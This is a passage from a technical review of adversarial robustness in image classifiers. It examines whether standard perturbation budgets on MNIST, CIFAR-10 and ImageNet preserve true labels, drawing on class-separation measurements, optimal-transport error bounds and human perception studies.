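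Yang and colleagues concede part of this, warning that a focus on curated benchmarks may create "a false sense of security" and that changes of bounded size are only a small portion of the possible attacks. They reply that adversaries are "few and far between", so a practical system has to be accurate on ordinary images first. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, suggests weighing accuracy on ordinary images against robustness to attacks according to how often attackers will be present. In one comparison the paper reproduces, one robust model was preferable to an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of cases.

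The argument from attackers also creates a difficulty for its proponents, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within any budget. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained at 0.3 on images in which they changed only background pixels, by any amount, and left the digit legible. The model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused an error, after a median of six attempts. A model could therefore agree with people everywhere in the 0.3 ball and still be easy to fool. If every legible image counts, a ball of any radius is a poor definition of security.

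Defenders of the norm-ball benchmark can answer that it was meant only as an exercise. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced it intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to score. That is a fair defense of the test, but it doesn't show that the budgets preserve the true label, which is the usual justification for them. If altered images have no labels, that claim is empty, and if the norm ball assigns their labels, it is true by definition. We can test the claim only if people's judgements can label images outside the dataset, so on the narrow question of whether a budget preserves the label, Tramèr and colleagues have the stronger case.

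### Images on which people disagree

The human oracle gives each image a single answer, but real people disagree about some images. The dataset's label at least doesn't depend on who is asked. A defender of the dataset's labels can also argue that images without a consensus have no true label, and that the success rate then depends on how the votes are counted, as it did for the automated attack at 0.3.

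Disagreement of this kind is unavoidable at the border between classes. As the bottom stroke of the I brightens, people probably won't all start to see an L at the same brightness. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) makes the related point that if every image in a connected set had to share its label with all its neighbours, the whole set would have one label. So a label can be constant around the images in a dataset, but not around every image that people can read.

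The simplest reply is to leave out the disputed images. The definition by Tramèr and colleagues already excludes illegible images, and one could also exclude images without a consensus. Diochnos and colleagues mention images designed to confuse people who have little time to look, for which "I do not know" would be a plausible answer. They also point to theories of learning in which the teacher may decline to label an example. Without the disputed images, 14 changed digits remain at 0.3. Disagreement makes the rate of such changes uncertain, but a single clear case refutes the claim that the budget always preserves the label.

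More than 90% of people agreed on every unaltered digit, so the 70% threshold is still a lower standard for the altered ones. A 90% threshold would be a fairer comparison, but Tramèr and colleagues don't report a count for it. The count at 0.3 would probably be smaller than 14.

The usual formula also handles disputed images poorly. If half of all people read an altered 3 as a 5, the formula still counts "5" as an error. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes instead that the model's probabilities match the distribution of labels at the altered image, which here could mean 50% for each digit. But the data don't determine that distribution for an image they can't produce, so someone would still have to ask people what they see.

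## Whether separation in a sample holds for new data

Yang and colleagues' theorem requires the classes to be far apart across the whole support, but they could measure the separation in only four datasets. A gap between classes in a dataset might reflect a real gap in the support, or it might exist only because the dataset has too few images to fill it.

### What a minimum distance shows

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes, so 1.125 billion pairs of training images have different labels. The minimum separation of 0.212 is the smallest distance among these pairs. Adding images creates new pairs and removes none, so the minimum cannot rise. Doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

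Even 1.125 billion pairs may be too few to include a close one, because two images are far apart in L-infinity distance if a single pixel value differs a lot. Suppose that the 3,072 values in two images vary independently, and that each has only a 1% chance of differing by more than 0.063, twice the usual budget. The probability that all 3,072 values are within 0.063 is 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 in 100 trillion, so the expected number of close pairs in the whole dataset is about 0.00004. The dataset would have to be about 150 times as large for the expected number to reach one, even though nothing in this example keeps the classes apart. Pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so real images come close more often than this, but it is hard to say how much more often.

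The test sets provide better evidence. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is within two budgets of a training image from another class. If the test images are a random sample, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images would be that close. This supports the argument by Yang and colleagues that close pairs are rare, but it covers only distances to the 50,000 training images. A new image could still be close to an image of another class that isn't in the dataset, and that must also be ruled out for the theorem to apply.

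### The same images with random labels

As a control, Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random and measured the distances again. The table shows the results alongside the separations for the true labels.

| Dataset | Twice the budget | Train-train, random labels | Train-train, true labels | Test-train, random labels | Test-train, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.737 | 0.290 | 0.812 |
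| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.125 | 0.212 | 0.098 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.094 | 0.102 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.224 |

When labels are assigned at random, images with different labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are still more than two epsilon budgets apart. In SVHN, this separation holds between test and training images but not within the training set. It fails in Restricted ImageNet because the dataset contains duplicate pictures, which random labelling can put in different classes.

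The nearest-class rule from the theorem would therefore have 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images with random labels. On new images with random labels, it would be right 10% of the time, like any other classifier. So a dataset can meet the theorem's condition even when its labels are unrelated to its images.

When ten class labels are assigned at random, the closest pair of images has a 90% chance of getting different labels. The random-label minimum is therefore usually close to the smallest distance between any two images in the dataset. For CIFAR-10, that distance is about twice what the budget requires. This seems to imply that separation at this scale partly reflects how sparsely the dataset samples the possible images, and doesn't show that the labels are meaningful. Yang and colleagues don't draw this inference from the control.

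They emphasise instead that the true labels separate the images better than random ones. The minimum separation of the training images is 70% larger with true labels on CIFAR-10, and more than three times as large on MNIST. The closest pairs must therefore tend to belong to the same class, which is evidence that L-infinity distance is related to what images show. On MNIST, the budget is 0.3 and the separation is compared with twice that, 0.6. The digits pass with their true labels and fail with random ones. The CIFAR-10 images pass at 0.031 with either set of labels, so the better separation of the true labels does not affect that result.

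The averages are less favourable to CIFAR-10 than the minimums. A training image is on average 0.479 from the nearest image with a different true label, and 0.476 from the nearest image with a different label when labels are assigned at random. So for a typical photograph, using true labels instead of random ones barely increases the distance. In MNIST the averages are 0.990 and 0.902, a larger gap. This difference between the datasets fits Park and colleagues' finding that copying the nearest training image's label works far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

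### Contrast, wrong labels and near-duplicates

Separation also depends on the contrast of the images. Suppose someone reduces the contrast of a whole dataset by moving every pixel value x towards mid-grey:

**x′ = 0.5 + c(x − 0.5)**

Here c is the share of the contrast that remains, and every distance between two images is multiplied by c. At 80% contrast, the minimum separation in MNIST's training set falls from 0.737 to 0.590. This is less than 0.6, twice the budget of 0.3, so some balls of different classes overlap and no classifier can be perfectly robust at that budget, although people can still read the digits. The same overlap would begin in SVHN at about two thirds of its contrast and in CIFAR-10 at about 30%.

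Raising the contrast has the opposite effect. If every pixel is either 0 or 1, any two different images are exactly 1 apart. A dataset of such images is separated at every budget below 0.5, whatever their labels, provided no image appears twice with different labels. MNIST is close to this extreme because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A fixed budget therefore means something different for two datasets with different contrast, even if they show the same things.

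Datasets can also be well separated despite containing wrong labels. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, inspected every training image that their adversarially trained and TRADES models classified differently from its label. In both MNIST and CIFAR-10, some of these labels were wrong, and ordinary models had learned them.

Yang and colleagues report leaving images out of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet but not MNIST, so MNIST's minimum separation of 0.737 should include its mislabelled digits. A 4 mislabelled as a 9, for example, must be at least 0.737 from every digit labelled 4. A single wrong label reduced SVHN's separation, but MNIST's digits are so far apart that its wrong labels had no visible effect.

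Wrong labels could matter much more with more data. Sanyal and colleagues prove that if even a small share of labels are wrong and the sample is dense enough, any classifier that perfectly fits its training set is vulnerable to attack. Suppose the data fall into 100 equally common clusters, each with radius ρ and images of only one class, and 1% of labels are wrong. With about 76,000 training images, there is a 95% chance that every cluster contains at least one mislabelled image. Any two images in a cluster are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can turn any new image into a mislabelled training image, which the classifier then gets wrong. This happens even if the true classes are far apart. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for cases where the true rule is robust, and attributes the vulnerability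 to fitting noise.

Current datasets are too sparse for the attack to work exactly this way at the budgets used for photographs. The random-label control suggests that even the closest test and training images in CIFAR-10 are about 0.1 apart, three times the budget. Sanyal and colleagues agree that real networks are far more vulnerable than memorised labels alone would make them. They attribute part of the remaining vulnerability to the overly simple boundaries that ordinary training produces between classes.

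Spreading a sample out can let a network memorise wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1 to make 4,000 training examples, then reversing some labels. With little noise, the examples of each digit were so close together that the network couldn't learn the wrong labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. With more noise, the network could separate the examples and learned every label, including the wrong ones. At some rates of mislabelling, its error on new unaltered examples stayed near zero while its error under attack rose sharply.

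Adversarial training resists wrong labels only partly. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and adversarially trained a network with a budget of 0.3. It failed to match the assigned labels of 997 training digits, 994 of them randomly labelled. If they relabelled 15% of the 60,000 training digits, about 8,100 labels would have been wrong, so the network would have learned roughly seven out of eight of them. Sparse sampling would explain this. With random labels, a digit is on average 0.902 from the nearest one with a different label, which is well over twice the budget, so a network can usually assign the wrong label throughout the ball around a mislabelled digit without affecting its neighbours.

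Robust networks also fail to learn some images that are unusual but correctly labelled. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of very similar training and test images where a robust network got both wrong and an ordinary network got both right. Such near-duplicates make the test set a weaker check on separation, because a test image that closely resembles a training image will be about as far from the other classes, and so adds little information about images unlike those in the training set.

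### How many errors overlap would force

The minimum separation depends only on the closest pair, so a single bad image can determine it. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) develops a measure that takes every pair into account. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the best way to move one distribution onto another. Here, it pairs off images from the two classes so that as many pairs as possible have overlapping balls. The more pairs overlap, the more errors an attacker can force.

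For a finite set of images, solving a matching problem gives a lower bound on the number of errors any classifier makes under attack. If the balls around two images of different classes overlap, any classifier must get at least one of the two wrong under attack. Pairs that share no image force separate errors, so the bound is the largest number of overlapping pairs that can be chosen without using any image twice.

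Suppose a sample has three 3s, called A, B and C, and three 7s, called P, Q and R. A is within 2ε of P and Q, B is within 2ε of Q, and no other 3 and 7 are that close. Any classifier makes at least one error on the pair A and P and at least one on the pair B and Q, so its robust error on the six images is at least 33%. A classifier can achieve this minimum by making errors only on A and Q, because every close pair includes one of them.

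Now suppose that A is a mislabelled 7 that lies within 2ε of P, Q and R, and that there are no other close pairs. All three pairs include A, so we can choose only one, and the bound falls to one error in six, or 17%. The minimum separation would fail both sets of images without distinguishing between them. With k images in each class and at most M pairs, the general formula is

**smallest possible robust error = M / 2k**

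Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier always reaches this minimum if any kind of classifier is allowed. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also computes the minimum by matching. Both approaches can give a positive bound even when a classifier makes no errors on unaltered images.

With more than two classes, three or more balls may share an altered image, and considering every combination quickly becomes impractical. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* that one can ignore the larger combinations without harm. They tested their algorithms on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

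On a given dataset, the bound rises above zero when the budget reaches half the minimum separation. For the training sets that Yang and colleagues measured, this threshold ranges from 0.047 for SVHN to 0.3685 for MNIST, and only the MNIST budget of 0.4 exceeds its dataset's threshold. Just past the threshold, the bound may be only one error in tens of thousands of images. At 0.4 on MNIST, it is at most 5%, because no more than 5% of training digits have a close enough neighbour in another class. At that budget, people read far more than 5% of the hand-edited digits as a different digit, but matching can't detect this because it uses only the dataset's labels.

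Yang and colleagues cite the zero bounds at typical budgets as further support for their conclusion, but bounds computed from the same kind of dataset aren't independent of the separation result. If no two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, there are no pairs to match and the bound is automatically zero.

A sample can also give a bound of zero when the true bound is large. Bhagoji and colleagues worked out the exact answer for two classes with normally distributed features. If the features are independent with standard deviation 1 and means of μᵢ for one class and −μᵢ for the other, with every μᵢ positive, then

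**smallest possible robust error = Q(α), where α² = Σ max(μᵢ − ε, 0)²**

Q(α) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds α. An attacker can move each mean towards zero by ε, and α measures the difference that remains.

The weak features in the task that Tsipras and colleagues invented have this form. With 10,000 of them and a mean of 0.03, the formula gives the middle column below. The last column is the bound from matching a sample of 60,000 examples. Those examples would almost certainly be too far apart for any balls to overlap.

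| Budget | Smallest possible robust error on new examples | Matching bound from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 15.9% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 0% |

At a budget of 0.03, an attacker can make the two classes identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing, but this can't be detected from the sample. More generally, a bound on error computed from a random sample is on average too low, because the best classifier for the sample can exploit chance patterns that won't recur in new data. A positive bound is therefore more informative than a bound of zero.

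The example shows that a zero bound can't rule out a high true bound for CIFAR-10, but it doesn't establish that the true bound is high, because real photographs don't consist of 10,000 independent noisy features.

Bhagoji and colleagues also applied the method to real images, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They focused on L2 distance because the classes were so far apart in L-infinity distance that the bounds were less interesting. Adversarially trained networks made more errors than the minimum set by the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially for CIFAR-10. Training failed completely beyond L2 budgets of 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST, 3.8 for MNIST and apparently 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

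Yet CIFAR-10 needed a much larger budget than the other two datasets before the bound reached 50%, and Bhagoji and colleagues took this to mean that its classes are better separated. So training failed earliest on the dataset with the widest gaps between classes in its sample. This may be partly because a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values as an MNIST image. With the same typical difference per value, the L2 distance is about twice as large, but the classes are no easier to learn.

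### When the label itself is uncertain

Matching also assumes that each image has one certain label. If people disagree about an image, no classifier can agree with all of them, however far the image is from every other class. For example, if 60% of people see a 3 and 40% see a 5, a classifier that answers "3" disagrees with 40%. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier could have given such uncertainty. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* attributes a limit on certified accuracy to this error.

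Judging roughly from the MNIST study by Tramèr and colleagues, uncertainty barely limits a classifier's accuracy on unaltered digits, since it could match a randomly chosen person's answer more than 99.8% of the time.

After the automated attack at 0.3, 12 of the 100 digits had no label that 70% of people agreed on. Any label a classifier gives one of those 12 disagrees with more than 30% of people, so its error over the 100 altered digits is at least 3.6%. The matching bound at the same budget is zero, which is consistent with this result because the bound uses only the dataset's labels, not people's labels for the altered images.

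Using uncertainty to bound the error has its own weakness, because someone has to measure or estimate how people would label images outside the dataset. Still, a separated dataset with one label per image can't show that the error is zero.

### Classifiers that exist but are hard to learn

Even if the classes are separated throughout the support, a network may have to be impractically large to classify new images robustly. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) compared the network sizes needed for a finite training set and for new data. For N separated training examples with d features, roughly N × d parameters are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 154 million for CIFAR-10. For new data, the number of parameters may have to grow exponentially with d.

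The proof uses points on a grid. One feature is slightly above a half for one class and slightly below a half for the other, so an ordinary classifier needs only that feature. An attacker can erase this small difference, so a robust classifier has to rely on the other features, and the classes can follow any pattern across the grid. With eleven features and a grid spacing of 0.2, there are nearly 10 million points, and each further feature multiplies that number by five. A network of moderate size can represent only a tiny share of the possible patterns, so for some patterns every network of that size makes many errors under attack.

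Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images, so the networks only had to fit a finite set of images. The theory predicts that a relatively small network can do this robustly. The networks' success is therefore not evidence that a network of the same size could be robust on the whole support of the data distribution.

Real images may be much easier for a network than an arbitrary pattern on a grid. Li and colleagues show that if the data vary in only k independent ways, the network's size has to grow exponentially with k rather than with the number of pixels. They cite an estimate that k is about ten for MNIST. They conjecture that poor robust accuracy on test images comes from the limits of practical networks rather than from the training methods, which Yang and colleagues had blamed. But a theorem about the hardest possible patterns can't establish that this is the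 cause for photographs.

A shortage of data is another possible cause. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a similar task in which a robust classifier exists but nobody could learn it from the available examples. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the task has 23 features. Each of the first 22 is either 1 or −1, giving about 4.2 million combinations, and a random table assigns a class to each combination. The last feature is very small, and its sign always matches the class.

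A classifier that reads the last feature is always right on unaltered examples, but an attacker can set that feature to zero. Correct classification then depends on the table, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of it. For the other combinations, predictions are no better than guesses, so robust accuracy averaged over all possible tables is below 51% for any learning method. The classes are at least 2 apart in L-infinity distance over the entire support, and someone who knew the whole table could classify every example correctly at any budget below 1, but this separation does not help in learning the table.

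Prach and Lampert also calculate how many images would always be enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.053. If the whole support of CIFAR-10 had the separation measured in its training set, 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images would be enough. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a better method might need far fewer, but it shows that separation alone guarantees little.

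More separation than the budget requires can make learning easier. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) studied classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. When the gap between the classes is only just wide enough for the budget, there are tasks with d features where any method's robust error after n examples is at least proportional to d/n, while the ordinary error can shrink in proportion to 1/n. When the gap is clearly wider than the budget requires, the robust error can also shrink in proportion to 1/n, regardless of d. CIFAR-10's measured separation is 3.4 times the minimum its budget requires, so this result favours the view that widely separated classes are learnable. However, the result requires that a flat boundary can make use of the gap and that the gap holds for every image that could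 be drawn, not only those in the sample. The CIFAR-10 measurements establish neither condition.

Experiments on real images suggest that the amount of training data is currently the main constraint. Prach and Lampert used subsets of CIFAR-10 to train networks whose outputs can't change faster than their inputs, which makes robustness easy to certify. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points at an L2 budget of 36/255, and extra computing time helped much less. The networks were large enough to fit the full training set robustly, so their size wasn't the constraint.

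One of their networks reached a certified accuracy of 61.7%. If each doubling of the data continued to add five points, reaching 95% would take about 100 times as much data, or about 5 million images. The true number is probably higher, because the gains on MNIST shrank as accuracy approached 100%. Generative models may supply some of the extra images, and Prach and Lampert found that the trend continued when they added generated images.

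They also looked in CIFAR-10 for weak but informative features like the last one in their artificial task. They used principal component analysis, which splits the images into patterns ordered by how much variation each explains. After they removed the 512 strongest patterns, only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network still classified about 85% of test images correctly. With only the 16 strongest patterns, which contain about 72% of the variation, an ordinary network learned almost the whole training set but classified only about 43% of test images correctly.

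Prach and Lampert then kept those 16 patterns and the weak ones but removed everything in between. An ordinary network trained on these images classified 86% of the test set correctly, while a robust one classified 35% correctly. CIFAR-10 therefore seems to resemble the artificial task somewhat, in that much of what helps a network classify new images is too faint to survive an attack.

More detailed labels may make up for some of the missing images. Sanyal and colleagues trained a network on the 100 narrow classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10, and added up its scores to predict broader classes. At every budget they tested, this network made fewer errors under attack than one trained directly on the broader classes. Neither network had adversarial training.

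## Whether budgets for photographs change what people see

The usual budgets for photographs are much smaller than those for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 lets an attacker change each pixel value by about a tenth of what a budget of 0.3 allows on a digit, and on ImageNet, 4/255 allows about a twentieth. A change that small can't add a bright stroke. But photographs contain faint edges and textures, and a CIFAR-10 photograph is only 32 pixels wide, so a slight change in the right place might still turn a picture of one animal into a picture of another.

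On CIFAR-10, perturbations within the standard budget seem to change what people see in only a few percent of images. On ImageNet, all the clear cases of such changes come from budgets several times larger than the standard one.

### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The best evidence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network that classified 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the research team then looked at the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong under attack. They chose one of the ten classes for each image and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

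The published averages imply that the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. GPT-4 did so for 44%. If people also recognised all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

Some of the images were hard to recognise before the attack. The network's accuracy on unaltered images implies that it misclassified 632 of them. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images. If they mean percentage points, people recognised about 89% of the unaltered versions, and an average judge made about 300 errors on those and 950 on the attacked ones. So the perturbation caused roughly 650 errors, or 6.5% of the test set, and the other 300 would probably have happened anyway. Every judge's accuracy fell by at least 21%, so the drop isn't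 due to one careless person.

People can mislabel an attacked image even if its class hasn't changed. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images are invalid. They call 39% of the invalid images "deceptive" because most judges chose the same wrong label as the network. The rest are "ambiguous" and show no clear object.

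| Result under attack at 8/255 | Test images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network gives the original label | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network is wrong, image is valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network is wrong, image is ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network is wrong, image is deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |

Only the deceptive images meet the definition of a changed label, because the class-change distance excludes images in which people see no class. The published examples include a cat that people see as a bird and a horse that they see as a dog. The original animal is much clearer in the unaltered versions.

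The true label of these images changes within a budget of 8/255, even though the balls of that radius around CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are far from overlapping. So the claim that 8/255 always preserves the label appears to be false, although the label was preserved for most of the images that people examined.

The 2.8% is much less certain than the size of the test set suggests. Only three people judged the images, and all of them belonged to the research team and knew the images had been altered. Two judges were enough for an image to count as deceptive, whereas the 70% threshold in the MNIST study would have required all three. The judges also saw the attacked version of each image before the original, which may have affected their second answer. The count also includes any images that people misread even without an attack.

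In other respects, 2.8% may be too low, because the judges saw only images that fooled this network. Nobody tried to change what people see in the other 7,371 images, and an attack designed to do so might succeed on some of them. Bartoldson and colleagues similarly note that the 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do if the attack had targeted them.

### How much of the remaining error this explains

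In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, an error of 24.72%. If attacks make 7.27% of test images invalid, as they did for the 2024 network, invalid images could explain about 29% of that error, and deceptive images alone about 11%. Using the average human error of 9.54% instead of 7.27% raises the 29% to 39%, but human error includes mistakes on images that were already hard before the attack.

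Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the model. For the network whose failures people checked, 1,902 of 2,629 failures were on images where at least some judges could still see the right class. Leaving out the other images as invalid raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This slightly overstates the gain, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. Leaving out any found among its successes would have made the increase smaller.

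On MNIST, changed labels make robust models look better than they are, but on CIFAR-10 they make the 2024 network look slightly worse than it is. On a deceptive CIFAR-10 image, the network changes its answer to the class that most of the judges also see, and the standard formula counts this as an error. Scoring the deceptive images by what people saw would add 2.8 points to the network's robust accuracy.

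If 2.8% of images can change class, a CIFAR-10 model that agrees with people can have a robust accuracy of at most about 97%. The best model scores more than 20 points lower. A model might still miss changes of class on particular images, but its robust accuracy alone doesn't prove that it does.

Bartoldson and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that perfect robustness at this budget is impossible. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a formula to their losses. With perfectly realistic training images, the formula is

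**loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E**

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains, which they estimate at 0.48. To convert a loss into an accuracy, they use a straight line,

**robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss**

which gives a limit of 89.8%. This is very close to the estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. A second version of the formula has an E of 0.52, which gives a limit of 86.8% on the same line.

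The agreement between the human estimate and the first limit doesn't establish that invalid images cause the limit. A network can still give the label that the formula counts as correct on an image that people misread, as the nearest-class rule would. The limit is also an extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used. Because the limit is a forecast for one family of networks and one way of training them, it doesn't contradict the proof by Yang and colleagues that a perfect classifier exists for separated classes.

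Invalid images may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker, ten-step training attack to a picture of a horse and got an image that could pass for either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would train the network to label the image "horse". This is a single example, and they call the result preliminary.

### CIFAR-10 at three and four times the budget

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether published budgets allow changes that mislead people. They recruited 399 people in the United States for three studies, one for each of the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw ordinary adversarial examples, which fool a network but aren't designed to fool people, and a third saw images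 altered within the same budget to mislead both.

The second group tests whether people label ordinary adversarial examples correctly, which shows whether a particular attack preserves the label. The budget itself preserves the label only if no change within it misleads people, and the third group tests this much more directly. Sharif and colleagues say that their results don't invalidate earlier adversarial examples. An attack can produce harmless changes even when its budget allows harmful ones.

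They conclude that people often see different objects or digits in two images that are close by the usual measures. Tramèr and colleagues cite the study as evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. That is about three times the standard budget of 8/255, so the result doesn't show how often labels change at the standard budget. It is another example of relabelling without overlap, because twice 25/255 is 0.196, which is below the measured separation of 0.212.

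Tsipras and colleagues used a robust model to turn images of one CIFAR-10 class gradually into another with a budget of 32/255, four times the standard. They compared these interpolations to those from generative models, which learn to produce new images. Their examples show what the budget allows, but not how often people change their answers. Tramèr and colleagues point out that some researchers have nevertheless tried to train CIFAR-10 models to keep their answers when images change by up to 32/255. Such a model could be robust only by ignoring some of the changes that turn one class into another.

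Twice 32/255 is 0.251, so at this budget some balls around CIFAR-10 images of different classes overlap. The overlap is probably rare, though, because a training image is on average 0.479 from the nearest image of another class.

### Comparing budgets on ImageNet

ImageNet studies use both L-infinity and L2 distance, which makes their budgets hard to compare. ImageNet pictures are commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in all. If an attacker changes every value by the full L-infinity budget, the L2 size of the change is about 388 times that budget (388 is roughly the square root of 150,528).

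| L-infinity budget | Largest possible L2 change |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 24.3 |
| 32/255 | 48.7 |

Any change within the standard budget of 4/255 therefore has an L2 size of at most 6.1, but an L2 budget of 6.1 also allows a few pixels to change by much more than 4/255.

### Small shifts in what people choose

A perturbation can influence people's answers without changing the class they see. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, measured this influence at L-infinity sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a certain class. In one experiment, people might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one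 picture to make neural networks lean towards "cat" and the other towards a different class.

About 390 people took part in each of three such experiments. They chose the picture that the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The bias grew with the size of the change and was measurable even at 2/255. In the omelette-style experiment, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials at that size, as if it determined one choice in 25 and they guessed on the rest. A neural network that wasn't used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3% of trials.

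People asked which of two altered pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat have to choose one, even if they see no cat in either. They can therefore show a small preference while still labeling both pictures as omelettes. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to classify a single altered image, the participants made relatively few errors even at 16/255, four times the ImageNet budget. The researchers conclude that the perturbations don't alter the apparent class.

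The experiments controlled in two ways for image quality, which could also explain the preference, since a perturbation might make one picture blurrier than the other. In one experiment, the comparison picture had the same perturbation flipped from left to right, which preserves its size and most of its statistics. In the omelette-style experiment, people saw the same pair under both questions, and their choices depended on which class the question named, which a difference in quality alone wouldn't produce.

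Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had earlier used a much larger change of 32/255 in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed 38 people ImageNet pictures for about 70 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attack used ten networks at once to push each picture towards the wrong class, and each network had an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye.

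People made more mistakes on these pictures than on unaltered ones. They also made more mistakes than when the same perturbation was upside down, so lower image quality can't fully explain the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control.

Elsayed and colleagues added a condition in which both choices were wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of an aeroplane so that the networks were more likely to classify it as a dog, then ask people whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the intended class more often than chance for every pair of classes tested. As with the omelettes, this shows that the alterations influenced people's choices, but it doesn't show that the image's label changed, because nobody could answer "aeroplane".

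The researchers chose 32/255 partly because they judged that people with unlimited time would still see the original class, and they say that people generally did. The brief display therefore tested quick perception rather than the true label. In a later test, Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the upside-down control. So the perturbation had some effect even without a time limit, but most people still gave the original answer at eight times the standard budget.

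The starting image probably matters too. In their supplement, Elsayed and colleagues show a cat that already looks somewhat like a dog. A change of only 8/255 makes it look more dog-like, even when viewed for a long time. They didn't use this picture in their experiment, and they say that the typical images they did use didn't fool people who had enough time. Still, a budget that is safe for most photographs can change what people see in a few that start near the border between two classes.

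### Which labels people could choose

The answers people are given to choose from can make them appear to agree with a network. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the labels networks give adversarial images, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes the importance of this finding. It found that agreement varied greatly between people and images, and fell to near chance after the researchers controlled for which images and possible answers were used. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

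Many of those images are not slightly altered photographs, so neither paper tests a standard budget. But the dispute is a reason to be cautious about any study that offers only a few answers, because someone who recognises nothing in an image still has to choose a class, and may choose the one that best matches a patch of colour.

Asking people whether they accept a label can overstate how often an attack changes what they see. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), crowd workers agreed with 22.01% of the networks' predictions on adversarial ImageNet pictures. Some of those labels may have fit the pictures before the attack, because a photograph can contain several objects while ImageNet gives it only one label. In one example, the network predicts "ambulance" because the attack makes it rely on a red cross that was already in the picture. Agreement shows a change only if people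 reject the label before the attack and prefer it to the original afterwards.

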